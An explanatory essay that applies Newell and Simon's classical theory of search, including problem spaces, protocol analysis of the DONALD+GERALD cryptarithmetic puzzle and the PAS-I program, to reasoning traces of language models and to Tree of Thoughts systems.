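# Classical definitions of search applied to the written reasoning of language models

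## What search means in the theory of Newell and Simon

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began working together in the 1950s, proposed that people and computers solve problems by searching. On their account, a solver starts from what it knows about a problem, applies a step that changes the situation, judges the result, and then either continues or returns to an earlier point and tries something else. Early artificial intelligence researchers took much of their vocabulary from this account, and it became psychologists' main theory of how people deal with unfamiliar problems. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, still called it the centerpiece of what psychologists understand about the subject, but judged it seriously incomplete.

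A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers, and the text before the answer is its reasoning trace. On a hard puzzle the trace can run to many pages. The model typically restates the problem, follows one line of reasoning for a while, writes something like "wait, that can't be right", and starts on another. This looks much like the process that Newell and Simon described.

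Claims that models search appear in debates about whether models plan, because planning in the classical sense means searching through possible courses of action. They also appear in debates about whether models optimize for a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

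### Generate-and-test

The simplest kind of search, which computer scientists call generate-and-test, generates candidates and tests each one. Suppose a thief wants to open a lock with three wheels, each showing a digit from 0 to 9, and knows nothing about the owner's choice. The thief can only generate candidates by dialing the 1,000 possible settings one after another, and test each by pulling the shackle. This takes about 500 tries on average. Successive candidates need not be related. Most thieves would count up from 000, but only to keep track of which settings they have tried, since a failure at 417 rules out only that setting.

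Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, start from an equally crude procedure to explain the Logic Theorist, a program they had written to find proofs in symbolic logic. One way to prove a theorem is to replace the variables in an axiom until it becomes the theorem. The crudest program would make these replacements in a fixed order, whatever the theorem, and compare each result with the theorem until the two matched. Newell and colleagues then let the theorem guide which replacements the program generates. Suppose the axiom is "p implies (q or p)" and the theorem is "r implies (r or r)". Comparing the first symbols shows that p has to become r, so the program never tries replacements that turn p into something else.

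The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It also skipped stored theorems that did not resemble the target, so it tried substitution in only about a tenth of them. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, most of them in under five minutes. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive algorithm would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes.

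The gain comes from information in the problem. In a fully random space, only exhaustive search will find a particular point. Simon and Newell illustrate this with combination safes in *Human Problem Solving*, their article on the state of the theory in 1970, though they add that skilled safecrackers know real safes are less random than that. If each wheel of the three-digit lock clicked faintly at its correct digit, the thief could set the wheels one at a time, trying at most 30 positions instead of 1,000. Heuristic search uses such information to decide what to try, and heuristics are the rules of thumb that exploit it.

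### Problem spaces

In Newell and Simon's theory, heuristic search takes place in a problem space, which has more structure than a list of candidates. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is an example with a small problem space. Four discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of the discs on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible arrangements, called states. An operator turns one state into another. In this puzzle, it moves the top disc from one peg to another that is empty or has a larger disc on top. Two moves are legal from the starting state, and three are legal from most others. The shortest solution takes 15 moves.

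Unlike the thief, who doesn't know the right setting but will recognize it on reaching it, the Hanoi player knows the final arrangement from the start and needs a route to it. A solver could still use generate-and-test on the four-disc puzzle, writing out complete sequences of 15 legal moves and checking where each one ends, but there are several million such sequences and only one works. A solver who thinks in states can do better by keeping the first nine moves of a sequence that goes wrong at the tenth. Even so, Simon and Newell observe that the four-disc puzzle gives adults some trouble and that the five-disc version, with only 243 states, is very hard for most people. They take this as a measure of how little trial and error people can do or will tolerate.

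In 1980, Newell defined a problem space as a set of symbolic structures, the states, and a set of operators that take a state as input and produce a state as output. A problem within that space adds initial states, goal states and path constraints, which restrict the route. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) reprint this definition in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* to use it in prompts, and illustrate it with the water-jug puzzle, where a solver has to measure out a given amount with two unmarked jugs. A state is the volume in each jug, and the operators fill a jug, empty it, or pour one into the other. The path constraints they list include bans on undoing the previous action and on returning to a state already on the path. They distinguish constraints, which determine what is legal, from search control, which determines what is preferable. These two bans could count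 as either, since pouring the water straight back wastes a move but is physically possible.

Anderson (1993) calls the state probably the most basic term in the theory. Newell and Simon used it to mean a state of knowledge, which is whatever the solver knows about the problem at a given moment and can retrieve in a fraction of a second. In a puzzle with wooden discs on pegs, the arrangement of the discs makes up most of this knowledge. But a player who works out that the largest disc cannot move until the other three are on the spare peg has reached a new knowledge state, although no disc has moved. Much of what a reasoning model writes is deduction of this kind, which changes what the text has established without changing the position.

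### The problem as given and the problem as represented

Simon and Newell separate the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is the way a particular solver represents it. The two can differ greatly, as VanLehn (1988) shows in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* with two people who heard the same puzzle. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds, and the solver must say how they can all get across. A nine-year-old girl took the problem to be about who is on which bank, and her only operator was a boat ride with a load the boat could carry. A sixty-year-old man treated it as arithmetic and answered that moving 400 pounds, 200 at a time, would take two trips. When asked how the boat got back after the first trip, he supposed there was some system of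 ropes. He moved to a space like the girl's only after the experimenter told him to assume that someone had to row the boat back.

The man was not working in the space of legal crossings when he gave his first answer, so an observer who checked it against a diagram of that space would wrongly mark it as an illegal move. Anyone who checks a model's trace against the official states of a puzzle could make the same mistake, because those states describe the task environment and the model may be working in some other representation.

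A change of representation can also remove the need to search. Simon and Newell ask how to arrange an elimination tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. The space of possible draws is far too large to explore. But each match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every arrangement takes 108 matches. A short trace with no exploration may therefore come from a good representation, and its shortness alone is not evidence that the problem was easy.

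### The formal version

Computer scientists usually state a search problem with three components:

- an initial state, s₀;
- a successor function, which for any state s returns the set of pairs (a, s′) such that operator a can apply in s and leads to s′;
- a goal test, which returns true or false for any state.

A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from s₀ to a state that passes the goal test. Nobody has to list the states in advance, because s₀ and the successor function determine them all. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) explain in *In Pursuit of Mind* that a solver generates states only by applying operators, and so produces a small part of the space. The states it has produced, each linked to the one it came from, form a search tree. VanLehn points out that people can solve a puzzle several times and still have no accurate idea of how many states it has.

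The goal test is the component most often missing outside puzzles. Someone who sets out to draw a pretty picture may not know what the finished state is until the drawing is half done. VanLehn calls such problems ill-defined.

VanLehn also gives a general procedure that covers every search of this type. The solver keeps a list of active states, which at first holds only the starting state. It picks a state from the list and an operator that can apply to it, applies the operator, and runs the goal test on the result. If the test fails, the solver adds the new states to the list, may remove some states, and repeats the cycle. The search fails if the list becomes empty. Algorithms differ in how they make these choices. For example, always picking the oldest state on the list gives breadth-first search, which proceeds level by level, while always picking the newest gives depth-first search, which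 follows a single path as far as it can.

The lock fits this scheme too, as a starting state with 1,000 successors. The formal definition therefore excludes very little, and we can't conclude much about a process from the fact that it can be written in this form. Simon and Newell put two choices at the center of the theory, which node (a state in the tree) to continue from and which operator to apply there. The thief has no real use for either choice, because he always continues from the same place and has no reason to prefer one setting to another. In the Tower of Hanoi, both choices matter at almost every step.

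VanLehn notes that people experience continuing from the newest state on the list as progress and going back to an old one as failure, so he divides the work between a "proceed strategy" and a "backup strategy". The backup strategy is backtracking, which means returning to an earlier state and continuing from it in a different way.

### Evaluation and the methods that use it

To choose well, a solver must evaluate how promising its options are. Evaluation differs from the goal test, which only determines whether a state is a solution. In the four-disc puzzle, the goal test checks whether all four discs are on the target peg, while a simple evaluation would count how many are already there. Evaluations can apply to states or to operators. The people Simon and Newell studied proving theorems evaluated states when they declined to go on because an expression was "too complicated to work with",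 and evaluated operators when they remarked that a certain rule looked applicable. Ohlsson distinguishes by timing between preferences, which a solver uses to pick an action before its outcome is known, and evaluations of outcomes, which it uses to decide whether to continue or back up.

Hill climbing is the simplest method that uses evaluation. At each step the solver moves to a state that scores better than the current one, as a walker in fog might reach a summit by always going up. Simon and Newell point out that the method is attractive because the time it takes depends on the height and steepness of the hill, not on the area around it.

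Hill climbing fails when reaching the goal requires moves that temporarily reduce the measure of progress, as in the Tower of Hanoi. In the shortest solution to the four-disc puzzle, the target peg holds two discs after the third move and none after the sixth, because the largest disc can only move to an empty peg. A hill-climbing method that measured progress by the number of discs on the target peg, and rejected every move that lowered it, would get stuck with two discs there.

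Means-ends analysis uses more information. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operator that would reduce it. If the operator cannot be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a subgoal, which the solver handles in the same way. In the Tower of Hanoi, the most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. Three discs block its move to the target peg, so the subgoal is to get those three onto the spare peg. That requires moving the second-largest disc, which has two discs on top of it, and so on down to a move that is legal now. The method produces the 15-move solution, including the stretch where hill climbing fails.

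Newell, Shaw and Simon built the method into the General Problem Solver, a 1957 program. Laird and Rosenbloom explain it with the example of a traveler going from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The traveler needs to fly because of the distance, but is not at the airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become problems of their own. The method was the core of Newell and Simon's theory for about ten years, until data from a wider range of tasks led them to treat it as a special case of extracting information from a problem space.

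In some problems, means-ends analysis reaches the solution without backtracking. Given AX + B = CX + D, a competent solver compares the equation with the desired form, which has X alone on the left, then removes CX from the right and B from the left, and divides by A − C. Each step modifies the previous equation to reduce a difference from the desired form. Under the theory, this is still search, through a tree with one branch.

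People also search at more than one level of detail. Simon and Newell report that subjects in the logic experiments often ignored the connectives in a formula, sketched a plan using the features that seemed essential, and then went back to the full expressions. A version of the General Problem Solver planned similarly but kept the abstract planning space strictly separate from the detailed one, whereas the human subjects moved freely between the two. An analyst of traces encounters the same mixture when "maybe factor first" appears next to a line of worked algebra and it is unclear whether the two belong to one space.

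The solver must also choose which state to go back to. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves, with little branching, to a position they can judge, then return to the base position and start another line. He called this progressive deepening, and every player he studied did it. Simon and Newell compare it with a strategy they call scan-and-search, in which the solver keeps a list of all the open positions, picks the most promising, explores a short way beyond it, adds the new positions and their evaluations to the list, and picks again. The solver therefore leaves a line that began well if a position on another line looks more promising. MATER, a chess program that used scan-and-search to find checkmating combinations, appeared to be a good deal more efficient than progressive deepening.

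Simon and Newell attribute the human habit to the limits of memory. Short-term memory holds only a few symbols, and storing a new one in long-term memory takes several seconds, so keeping a list of open positions would take more time than it saved. When the current position stays visible, as on paper, people mostly continue from it and back up only when in serious trouble.

A language model writing a trace works under different limits. The text it has written stays available as input, up to some maximum length, so it has something like the list that scan-and-search requires. Simon and Newell allowed for such cases when they remarked that a system with faster storage might look for solutions in quite different ways. A trace that jumps among partly explored lines could therefore be as much a search as one that reads like a chess player's analysis. If a trace does show progressive deepening,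 the model may have learned the pattern from human writing in its training data, rather than needing it because of limited memory.

### Six questions for a trace

Critics of the theory complained that it explains behavior only after someone has supplied the problem space. Simon and Newell conceded that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about where problem spaces come from. The complaint is stronger for traces, because an analyst who is free to pick the states and operators after reading the text can describe nearly any piece of writing as a path through some space. Loose current usage makes this easier, since Ohlsson observes that "problem space" has come to mean little more than "context". The claim that a trace contains a search is informative only if the analysis could have shown that it doesn't.

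Newell and colleagues raised a second difficulty in a 1958 footnote about people who think aloud. They wrote that thinking aloud is behavior like any other, and that what it reveals about the person's internal processes is a separate question. The problem was easier with the Logic Theorist, because they had written the program and could determine exactly how its printed record corresponded to its internal steps. Nobody can yet do that in general for a language model, so its trace is less like a program's log than like the transcripts of human speech from which Newell and Simon drew what they called problem behavior graphs. Finding part of a search in the trace doesn't show whether that part influenced the answer.

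With both difficulties in mind, six questions can be put to any trace, one for each part of a search.

1. State: can a reader say, at a given point, what situation the model has reached? The answer is no if the text does not fix the situation, or if careful readers working independently reconstruct different ones.
2. Operator: does each state come from an identifiable earlier state by a type of step that recurs? It is a no if the states merely stand side by side, and also if the analyst needs a new operator for every step, since the list of operators then only repeats the trace.
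3. Generation: does the model put forward more than one possible solution or next step? Naming an option is enough, even if the model never pursues it. A single line of derivation without alternatives gets a no, however good the derivation is.
4. Evaluation: does the model judge how promising a state or step is, apart from checking whether it has the solution? If the only verdicts are final checks, the answer is no. The same goes for remarks such as "this looks promising" when they bear no relation to any feature of the state.
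5. Selection: do the evaluations bear on which state the model continues from, which operator it applies, or which candidate it adopts? A model that rates one option highest and regularly goes on with another gives a no, and so does one whose next step would be the same if someone deleted or reversed the evaluations.
6. Backtracking: does the model return to an earlier state and continue from it differently? Going back to the very beginning counts if the new line departs from the old one. The word "wait" does not count by itself, and the answer is no where the model only corrects a slip in place, or works through the same steps again and arrives where it was.

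## The cryptarithmetic protocols: turning spoken reasoning into a search graph

A protocol is the transcript of a person thinking aloud while solving a problem. Newell and Simon developed a particularly careful way of reading one on cryptarithmetic, a type of puzzle in which letters stand for digits and the solver has to recover the digits. Their best-known example is an addition:

```
   DONALD
 + GERALD
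 --------
   ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver starts with the hint that D = 5. That leaves nine letters to match with nine digits, which can be done in 9! = 362,880 ways. Simon and Newell calculate that someone who made and tested five assignments a minute would need about a month. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less, enough time to test only 50 assignments at that rate, so they can't be trying complete assignments until one adds up.

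### Crossing the space without trial and error

A solver can do much better by always working on the column that the known digits constrain most. If two digits in a column are known, arithmetic gives the third. The solver then carries the new digit into every other column where its letter appears, and picks a column again. With the columns numbered from the right, the reasoning can go like this:

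1. Column 1 is 5 + 5, so T = 0, and 1 carries into column 2.
2. In column 5, adding E to O gives O again. That happens only if E is 0 and nothing carries in, or if E is 9 and 1 carries in. T already has 0, so E = 9, and 1 carries into column 6.
3. Column 2 is L + L + 1, so R is odd. Column 6 is 5 + G + 1, so R is greater than 5. That leaves 7 and 9, and E has 9, so R = 7.
4. In column 3, A + A plus any carry ends in 9. Since 9 is odd there must be a carry, and A is 4 or 9. So A = 4.
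5. Column 2 therefore has to produce that carry, which means that L + L + 1 is 17 and L = 8.
6. Column 6 is now 5 + G + 1 = 7, so G = 1.
7. The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain for N, B and O. Column 4 requires N + 7 to equal B + 10, so N is 3 more than B. Hence N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2.

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. Simon and Newell found that the people who solved the puzzle worked out the letters in roughly this order.

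Like the solution of AX + B = CX + D, this derivation is a search under the problem-space definition, and here the solver also has to choose the next column at each step. It hardly qualifies under generate-and-test, because the solver never proposes an assignment that fails. A written record of exactly these seven steps, with occasional remarks about why a column looked promising, would show states, operators, evaluation and selection, but no generation or backtracking.

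The order in which a solver fixes the letters is limited evidence about how the solver works, because any error-free solver using this heuristic, human or machine, would have to follow roughly the same order. Simon and Newell do count the match as evidence that people work serially with a small short-term memory, since the method needs little more memory than the sheet of paper on which digits replace letters. But they add that an analyst mostly learns from such a protocol how the parts of the puzzle depend on each other. If a language model fixed T first and O last, the order alone wouldn't show whether it had exploited the same dependencies or had read a solution to this much-discussed puzzle during training.

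People also make mistakes, which an analysis of the puzzle can't predict. One of Newell's subjects, S3, decided that the L's had to be 3's. That satisfies column 2, since 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, but it leaves column 3 without the carry it needs. Later he supposed that O was 1, and at another point he used 9 for R and so ruled it out for E, although E is 9 in the solution. The puzzle can be solved through a direct sequence of steps, but S3 did not follow one, and his protocol runs to more than 280 phrases.

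### From tape to graph

Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, use the start of S3's session to explain how an analyst turns speech into a diagram of a search. Subjects had instructions to talk the whole time and say whatever was on their mind, however trivial or indiscreet. If a subject fell silent for more than a moment, the experimenter said "please talk". A tape recorder ran throughout, and the experimenter noted each time the subject wrote something and when it happened.

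The analyst first cuts the transcript into short phrases, each about one topic. In the first 25 phrases, S3 restates the rules, observes that each D is 5 and concludes that T is zero. He writes it down, asks himself whether there are any other T's, and finds none. He then looks over the A's, L's and R's and notices that two L's make an R with 1 carried. He concludes that R has to be odd because "any two numbers added together has to be an even number".

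Taken literally, that reason is false, since 2 + 3 is odd. S3 is looking at L + L, and presumably means that any number added to itself is even. The analyst has to infer this from the puzzle, so coding a protocol requires interpretation even in a task this narrow.

Next, the analyst works out what S3 knew at each point and writes it in a fixed notation. For S3, the notation has seven forms of statement. A letter can be equal to a digit by inference, equal to it by assumption, or possibly equal to it. A letter or carry can also be odd, even, greater than a digit, or less than a digit. After phrase 7, S3's knowledge state contains D = 5, T = 0 and a carry of 1 into column 2. After phrase 22, it also records that R is odd.

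The analyst then names the operators. Four were enough for S3's problem space.

| Operator | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PC, process column | Works out what a column implies about its letters and carries | L + L + 1 makes R, so R is odd |
| AV, assign value | Gives a letter or carry a value by assumption | "Suppose O were 1" |
| GN, generate | Lists the values a letter or carry could have | R is odd and above 5, so it is 7 or 9 |
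| TD, test digit | Checks whether a letter can have a certain digit | E can't be 9 once R has it |

After identifying the states and operators, the analyst draws the problem behavior graph. Each box is a knowledge state, and each line between boxes is an operator. Time runs from left to right, then down the page. When the subject returns to an earlier state, the analyst starts a new row below it with a new box, even if the knowledge is the same.

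The first return in S3's graph comes almost at once. He processes column 2 in phrase 22 and finds that R is odd, and by phrase 25 he has processed the same column again to justify the conclusion. The graph shows this as a back-up, but S3 has repeated a step and ended up where he was, so it isn't backtracking. Counting the rows in a problem behavior graph would therefore overstate how often the subject abandoned a line of reasoning. Counting returns in a model's trace without checking what follows them risks the same error.

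### Rules that predict the next step

A graph describes one session. To explain the session, Newell looked for an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, that would generate the same steps. At every state, the first rule whose condition holds determines the action, and the process repeats from the new state. Computer scientists call this a production system.

Waterman and Newell print four of S3's rules in simplified form:

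- If a letter has just received a value, find a column that contains it and process that column.
- If the goal is to find the value of a letter, find a column that contains it and process that column.
- If the goal is to find the values of a set of letters, pick one of them and make its value the goal.
- If the solver has inferred a digit for a letter, test whether the letter can have it.

Starting from D = 5, the first rule finds and processes column 1, which gives T = 0 and the carry. The last rule tests the 0 and accepts it. The first rule then searches for another column with a T and finds none, just as S3 did when he asked himself whether he had any more T's. With nothing new to use, the third rule picks R from the remaining letters, and the second finds and processes column 2, which shows that R is odd. These rules don't reproduce S3's second pass through the column. The full system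 needs further rules for that.

The rule system's match with the question about the T's is more impressive than its match with T = 0, because the puzzle doesn't force the solver to ask that question. Almost any competent solver would get T = 0 from 5 + 5, but only some methods would lead the solver to look for a second T at that point.

A set of rules can also reproduce a session perfectly without explaining it. This happens if the analyst writes one rule for every box in the graph, with the whole knowledge state as its condition. Waterman and Newell start from such a list and define the real task as replacing it with a much shorter one that reproduces the same session. They apply the same standard to single operators. S3's session contains 70 recorded uses of "process column", and a table of all 70 inputs and outputs would account for every one. But it would also imply that S3 had memorized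 facts such as R being odd, when he had plainly worked them out. By 1971 there were two hand-written programs for this operator, and neither matched all 70 cases.

In *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*, VanLehn (1989) fitted a whole set of rules to an existing protocol from another puzzle. A woman had worked on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi for about 90 minutes. VanLehn wrote rules for her strategies, then had a computer list every sequence in which the rules could have fired and keep the one that best matched what she said. This model accounted for 96% of the lines in the protocol. That is high for free speech, but VanLehn used the same protocol to choose both the rules and the sequence, so the figure measures how well the model describes this session, and the model might do much worse on her next one.

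Coarser descriptions constrain a theory far less. Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon, the psychologists who first published her protocol, summarized it as four strategies that she adopted one after another, and wrote a program that made the same changes. Ten years later VanLehn listed three more programs that made some or all of those changes by very different means. One analyzed search trees to learn which paths to avoid, and another used a neural network. Coding schemes that label long stretches of a protocol, such as the episodes that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld introduced, have the same weakness when used to infer a mechanism.

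### Programs that drew the graph

Coding a protocol by hand takes a very long time, and two analysts may infer different states. Waterman and Newell hoped a program would be faster and, because it followed fixed rules, more objective. The first version, PAS-I, read phrases from a cryptarithmetic protocol and produced a problem behavior graph in four stages.

The first stage searches each phrase for key words. From "2 L's equal an R" it extracts the equation L + L = R. It does not parse grammar, partly because people thinking aloud often speak ungrammatically, and partly because so few things can be said about the puzzle that key words capture much of the meaning. PAS-I could not use some remarks, such as S3's sensible question about whether there could be another letter in front of the R, meaning that the sum might have a seventh digit.

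The second stage combines fragments. If S3 says that G is 1 in one phrase and mentions a 2 in the next, the program records that G is 1 or 2. It also reduces connectives such as "because", "therefore" and "then" to a few standard relations, and makes a first guess at which pieces of knowledge were an operator's inputs and which were its outputs.

In the third stage, PAS-I fills in missing steps. It assumes that each piece of knowledge came from an operator and remains available once the subject has it. Suppose the subject mentions that R is 7 without saying why. The program lists the operators that could have produced this result, then those that could have produced their inputs, and continues working backwards. It keeps the history that best agrees with what the subject already seemed to know. The fourth stage adds the completed steps to the graph. If a new result contradicts something in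 the graph, the program removes the assumption that led to the conflict and the steps after it, then continues from the state before that assumption.

This gap-filling is reasonable, because people skip steps when they talk, but it makes PAS-I produce a connected graph whether or not the thinking was connected. The program could assign the same history to a subject who guessed that R was 7 and one who derived it silently. Waterman and Newell acknowledge that they had not checked whether other graphs would fit the same words. They demonstrate the program with examples, some of them artificial, and do not report how often it agreed with human coders.

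PAS-I also started from a transcript that a person had typed up from the tape and cut into phrases. Waterman and Newell thought that three simple rules about topic, syntax and pauses would divide S3's protocol correctly about 75% of the time, but much of the information these rules need comes from the transcriber's punctuation. Without the sound of the tape, a program can't easily tell "suppose I make this a 6" from "suppose I make this A 6". Model traces are easier to divide because they come with punctuation and paragraph breaks, though a paragraph break may not mark the end of a step.

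PAS-I's largest assumption was the problem space. The researchers specified the kinds of knowledge a subject could have and the operators that could produce them, and this choice affected every stage. If they thought a subject did not reason about odd and even numbers, they would leave those words out of the program's vocabulary, and the program would then skip any remark that R was odd. An analyst with the wrong problem space would thus tend to get a graph with missing steps and little in it to show why. Waterman and Newell sketched how a program might collect the elements of a problem space from a transcript, but said they could not yet automate the knowledge of how to use a new space.

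Their next program, PAS-II (1973), was no longer limited to cryptarithmetic and worked interactively with a researcher. In 1971 they had advised against aiming to divide the work between person and machine, because it would lead them to underestimate what a program could do. But a program that handles any task needs someone to describe each task to it. Language models can now do much of the reading that PAS-I did with key words, and can also propose a problem space. The analyst still has to test that proposal in the same way, by fixing the states and operators in advance and checking whether they fit text the analyst has not yet seen.

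### When spoken reasoning is evidence of thinking

All of this assumes that what people say while solving a problem reflects how they solve it. In the standard defense, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report the information they are attending to without changing the course of their thinking, although talking may slow them down. Asking for reasons is different, because the person must also work out an explanation. The instructions to S3 fit this account well, since they asked him to say whatever was on his mind and never to justify it.

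Spoken reasoning can even reveal changes in strategy that don't show in a person's moves. The woman in VanLehn's study solved the five-disc puzzle three times with exactly the same moves, and her only non-optimal move was the first of the session. But what she said shows that she went from setting goals for single discs to setting goals for whole stacks of them.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, by contrast, collected cases in which people failed to report what had influenced them, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Ericsson and Simon replied that such questions ask about causes people never attended to, so people can only infer the answers. On that view, the shoppers' failure doesn't count against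 recording what a person says during a task.

Reber and Kotovsky (1997), in *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, present a harder case, because their subjects solved the same kind of puzzle that Newell and Simon studied. Five balls sit in five boxes on a screen, and the solver has to get them all out. A ball can move only when its box is open, and the boxes open and close as balls move, following a rule that the solver isn't told. The rightmost ball can always move. Any other ball can move only if the ball immediately to its right is in its box and all the balls further right are out.

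The problem space has only 32 states, arranged in a single line. Each end state has one legal move, and every other state has two, one toward the goal and one away from it. Solvers start 21 moves from the goal, so someone who never undid a move, except when forced to at the far end, would finish in 21 or 41 moves. Yet people usually take five to ten minutes. They tend to measure progress by how many balls are out, so they repeatedly turn around at the part of the route that requires putting three balls back in.

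Participants in Reber and Kotovsky's study did much better on their second attempt at the puzzle, so they had clearly learned something. The learning took effort, because an additional task that occupied their working memory slowed their first solution but not their second. Yet they could not say what they had learned. Reber and Kotovsky asked them afterwards, tested them on specific facts about the puzzle, and showed them possible strategies to see whether they recognized their own, but none of these methods revealed the knowledge. Recordings of people thinking aloud suggested that they were also unaware of learning while it happened, so the problem was not just that they had forgotten by the time they were asked.

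An analyst could still draw an accurate problem behavior graph for these solvers, because the states and moves are all on the screen. But the graph would not show the reasons for choosing one move over the other, which are what improved. A protocol is therefore most likely to miss evaluation and selection, even where it records the other parts of a search completely.

Protocols also leave out options that people consider but don't mention. Newell and Simon (1964) note in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, a study of one chess player's protocol, that this makes any count of positions too low. They thought the true number could be at most double the estimate. Players seemed to consider at most about a hundred positions in up to fifteen minutes, while chess programs of the time examined anywhere from 50 to 800,000. An error of that size doesn't affect whether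 people search like the programs at the upper end, though it would matter a great deal in determining whether a player considered one particular move.

### How a model's trace differs

S3 spoke into a tape recorder but never heard the tape, so he would have solved the puzzle in much the same way if the recorder had broken down. A language model uses its own trace as input as it continues, so the trace can help solve the problem as well as record how it was solved.

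The nearest equivalent in the cryptarithmetic experiments is the sheet of paper on which S3 wrote his digits. After he replaced T with 0, he could look at the 0 instead of remembering it, and if he had written a wrong digit, he might have reasoned from it. A trace resembles both the tape recording and the paper. PAS-I's assumption that knowledge stays available once the subject has produced it is closer to the truth for a model than for people, who forget and for whom it was only an approximation.

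However, a model may not use the reasons it has written down, even though they are available to it. It also computes a great deal internally before it produces each word, and that computation may settle the next step without relying on those reasons. Ericsson and Simon's defense of verbal reports doesn't resolve this, because it rests on facts about human attention and short-term memory. Their subjects were also simply asked to say what was on their minds, whereas developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This favors text that leads to such answers, whether or not it describes how the model reached them.

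On the other hand, an experimenter can stop a model partway through a trace, change a 7 to a 9 in what it has written, and let it continue from the altered text, as later experiments on search in board games do. Newell could not have returned S3 to phrase 22 of his session, made him believe that R was even, and had him continue from there.

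## Tree of Thoughts: search run by an outside program

The six questions are easiest to answer when an ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model only for particular jobs. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, inspired by work that Newell, Shaw and Simon began in the 1950s. The program stores a tree of partial solutions. It prompts the model with one of them to get possible next steps, which the paper calls thoughts, then prompts the model again to judge the results. The program uses these judgments to decide where to continue.

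The program's code defines the parts of the search, and a researcher can print the whole tree, so nobody has to infer from the model's prose whether Tree of Thoughts is a search.

### The original experiments

One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. At each level, the program had GPT-4 propose operations and judge whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program then kept only the five best-rated positions. This method solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out one solution step by step.

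These results come from a 2023 model that had no training in long reasoning, so they are weak evidence of what current models need. They also don't involve backtracking, since the program expanded each kept position only once and could never recover one it had dropped.

The program did backtrack on small crosswords, where it filled in one word at a time and went back when GPT-4 rated a remaining clue impossible to fill. It got 60% of the words right, but only 20% when Yao and colleagues switched backtracking off. Without the "impossible" verdicts, it got about 41% right but reached complete solutions to three puzzles it had otherwise missed. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words because they were rare or obsolete.

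### Sharon's formal version

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes such systems in the vocabulary of search theory. A thought is a stretch of text that the model generates up to some stopping point, such as the end of a line. A state is the problem prompt followed by a sequence of thoughts:

s = [z₀, z₁, z₂, …, zₜ]

Here z₀ is the prompt and each later z is a thought. The initial state is [z₀], and the successor function appends one more thought, so every successor of s has the form s + [zₜ₊₁].

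The state has to include the whole sequence because the model keeps no memory between calls. The outside program, which Sharon calls the search agent, keeps the list of open nodes, removes unpromising ones and picks the next one to expand.

Besides the strategy for exploring the tree, Sharon lists the evaluation of partial solutions and the goal test as separate components, because some earlier descriptions combined those two. In the Game of 24, the model's guess that 4 and 6 can make 24 is an evaluation. Checking whether the finished expression equals 24 is a goal test, which a few lines of code can do.

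Sharon's worked example uses Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle. Block A sits on B, B sits on C, and C is on the table. The goal is to have C on B. Suppose the search has reached a state with two thoughts after the prompt, which put A on the table and then B on A. A simulator runs these moves and reports that the goal has not been reached, so the program asks the model for next steps and gets three:

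- Put A on C. This is illegal, because B is on top of A, so the program discards it.
- Put C on B. This reaches the goal after three moves, so its cost is 3 and its estimated remaining distance is 0.
- Put B on the table. This also costs three moves, and the model estimates that at least one more is needed, for a total of 4.

The program picks the state with the lowest total, runs the goal test on it, and returns the plan. This process has every part of a search except backtracking, which the program would need only if the first path it followed failed.

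### Where the classical definitions stop fitting

In the Tower of Hanoi, the successor function returns every legal move from a given state, and the same moves each time. A language model can't list every possible next thought in free text. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it writes in) and a thought is ten tokens long, there are 10⁵⁰ possible next thoughts. The program therefore samples a few, and a second request from the same state may produce different ones.

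A program that runs out of states after trying every legal move has proved that the puzzle has no solution, but a Tree of Thoughts program may run out because the model never proposed the right step. Some systems use Monte Carlo tree search, which can sample from a promising state repeatedly. Sharon notes that its convergence proofs assume that the value estimates stabilize, which may not happen with a language model.

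Cost is also harder to define. A Hanoi player can count moves, but a line of reasoning has no obvious measure of cost. Sharon's survey covers twelve applications of search to language models, and eight of them assign no cost. A program can count thoughts, or assign a higher cost to thoughts that are less probable under the model. The second method penalizes long solutions even when every step is good, because each extra thought multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by a number below one.

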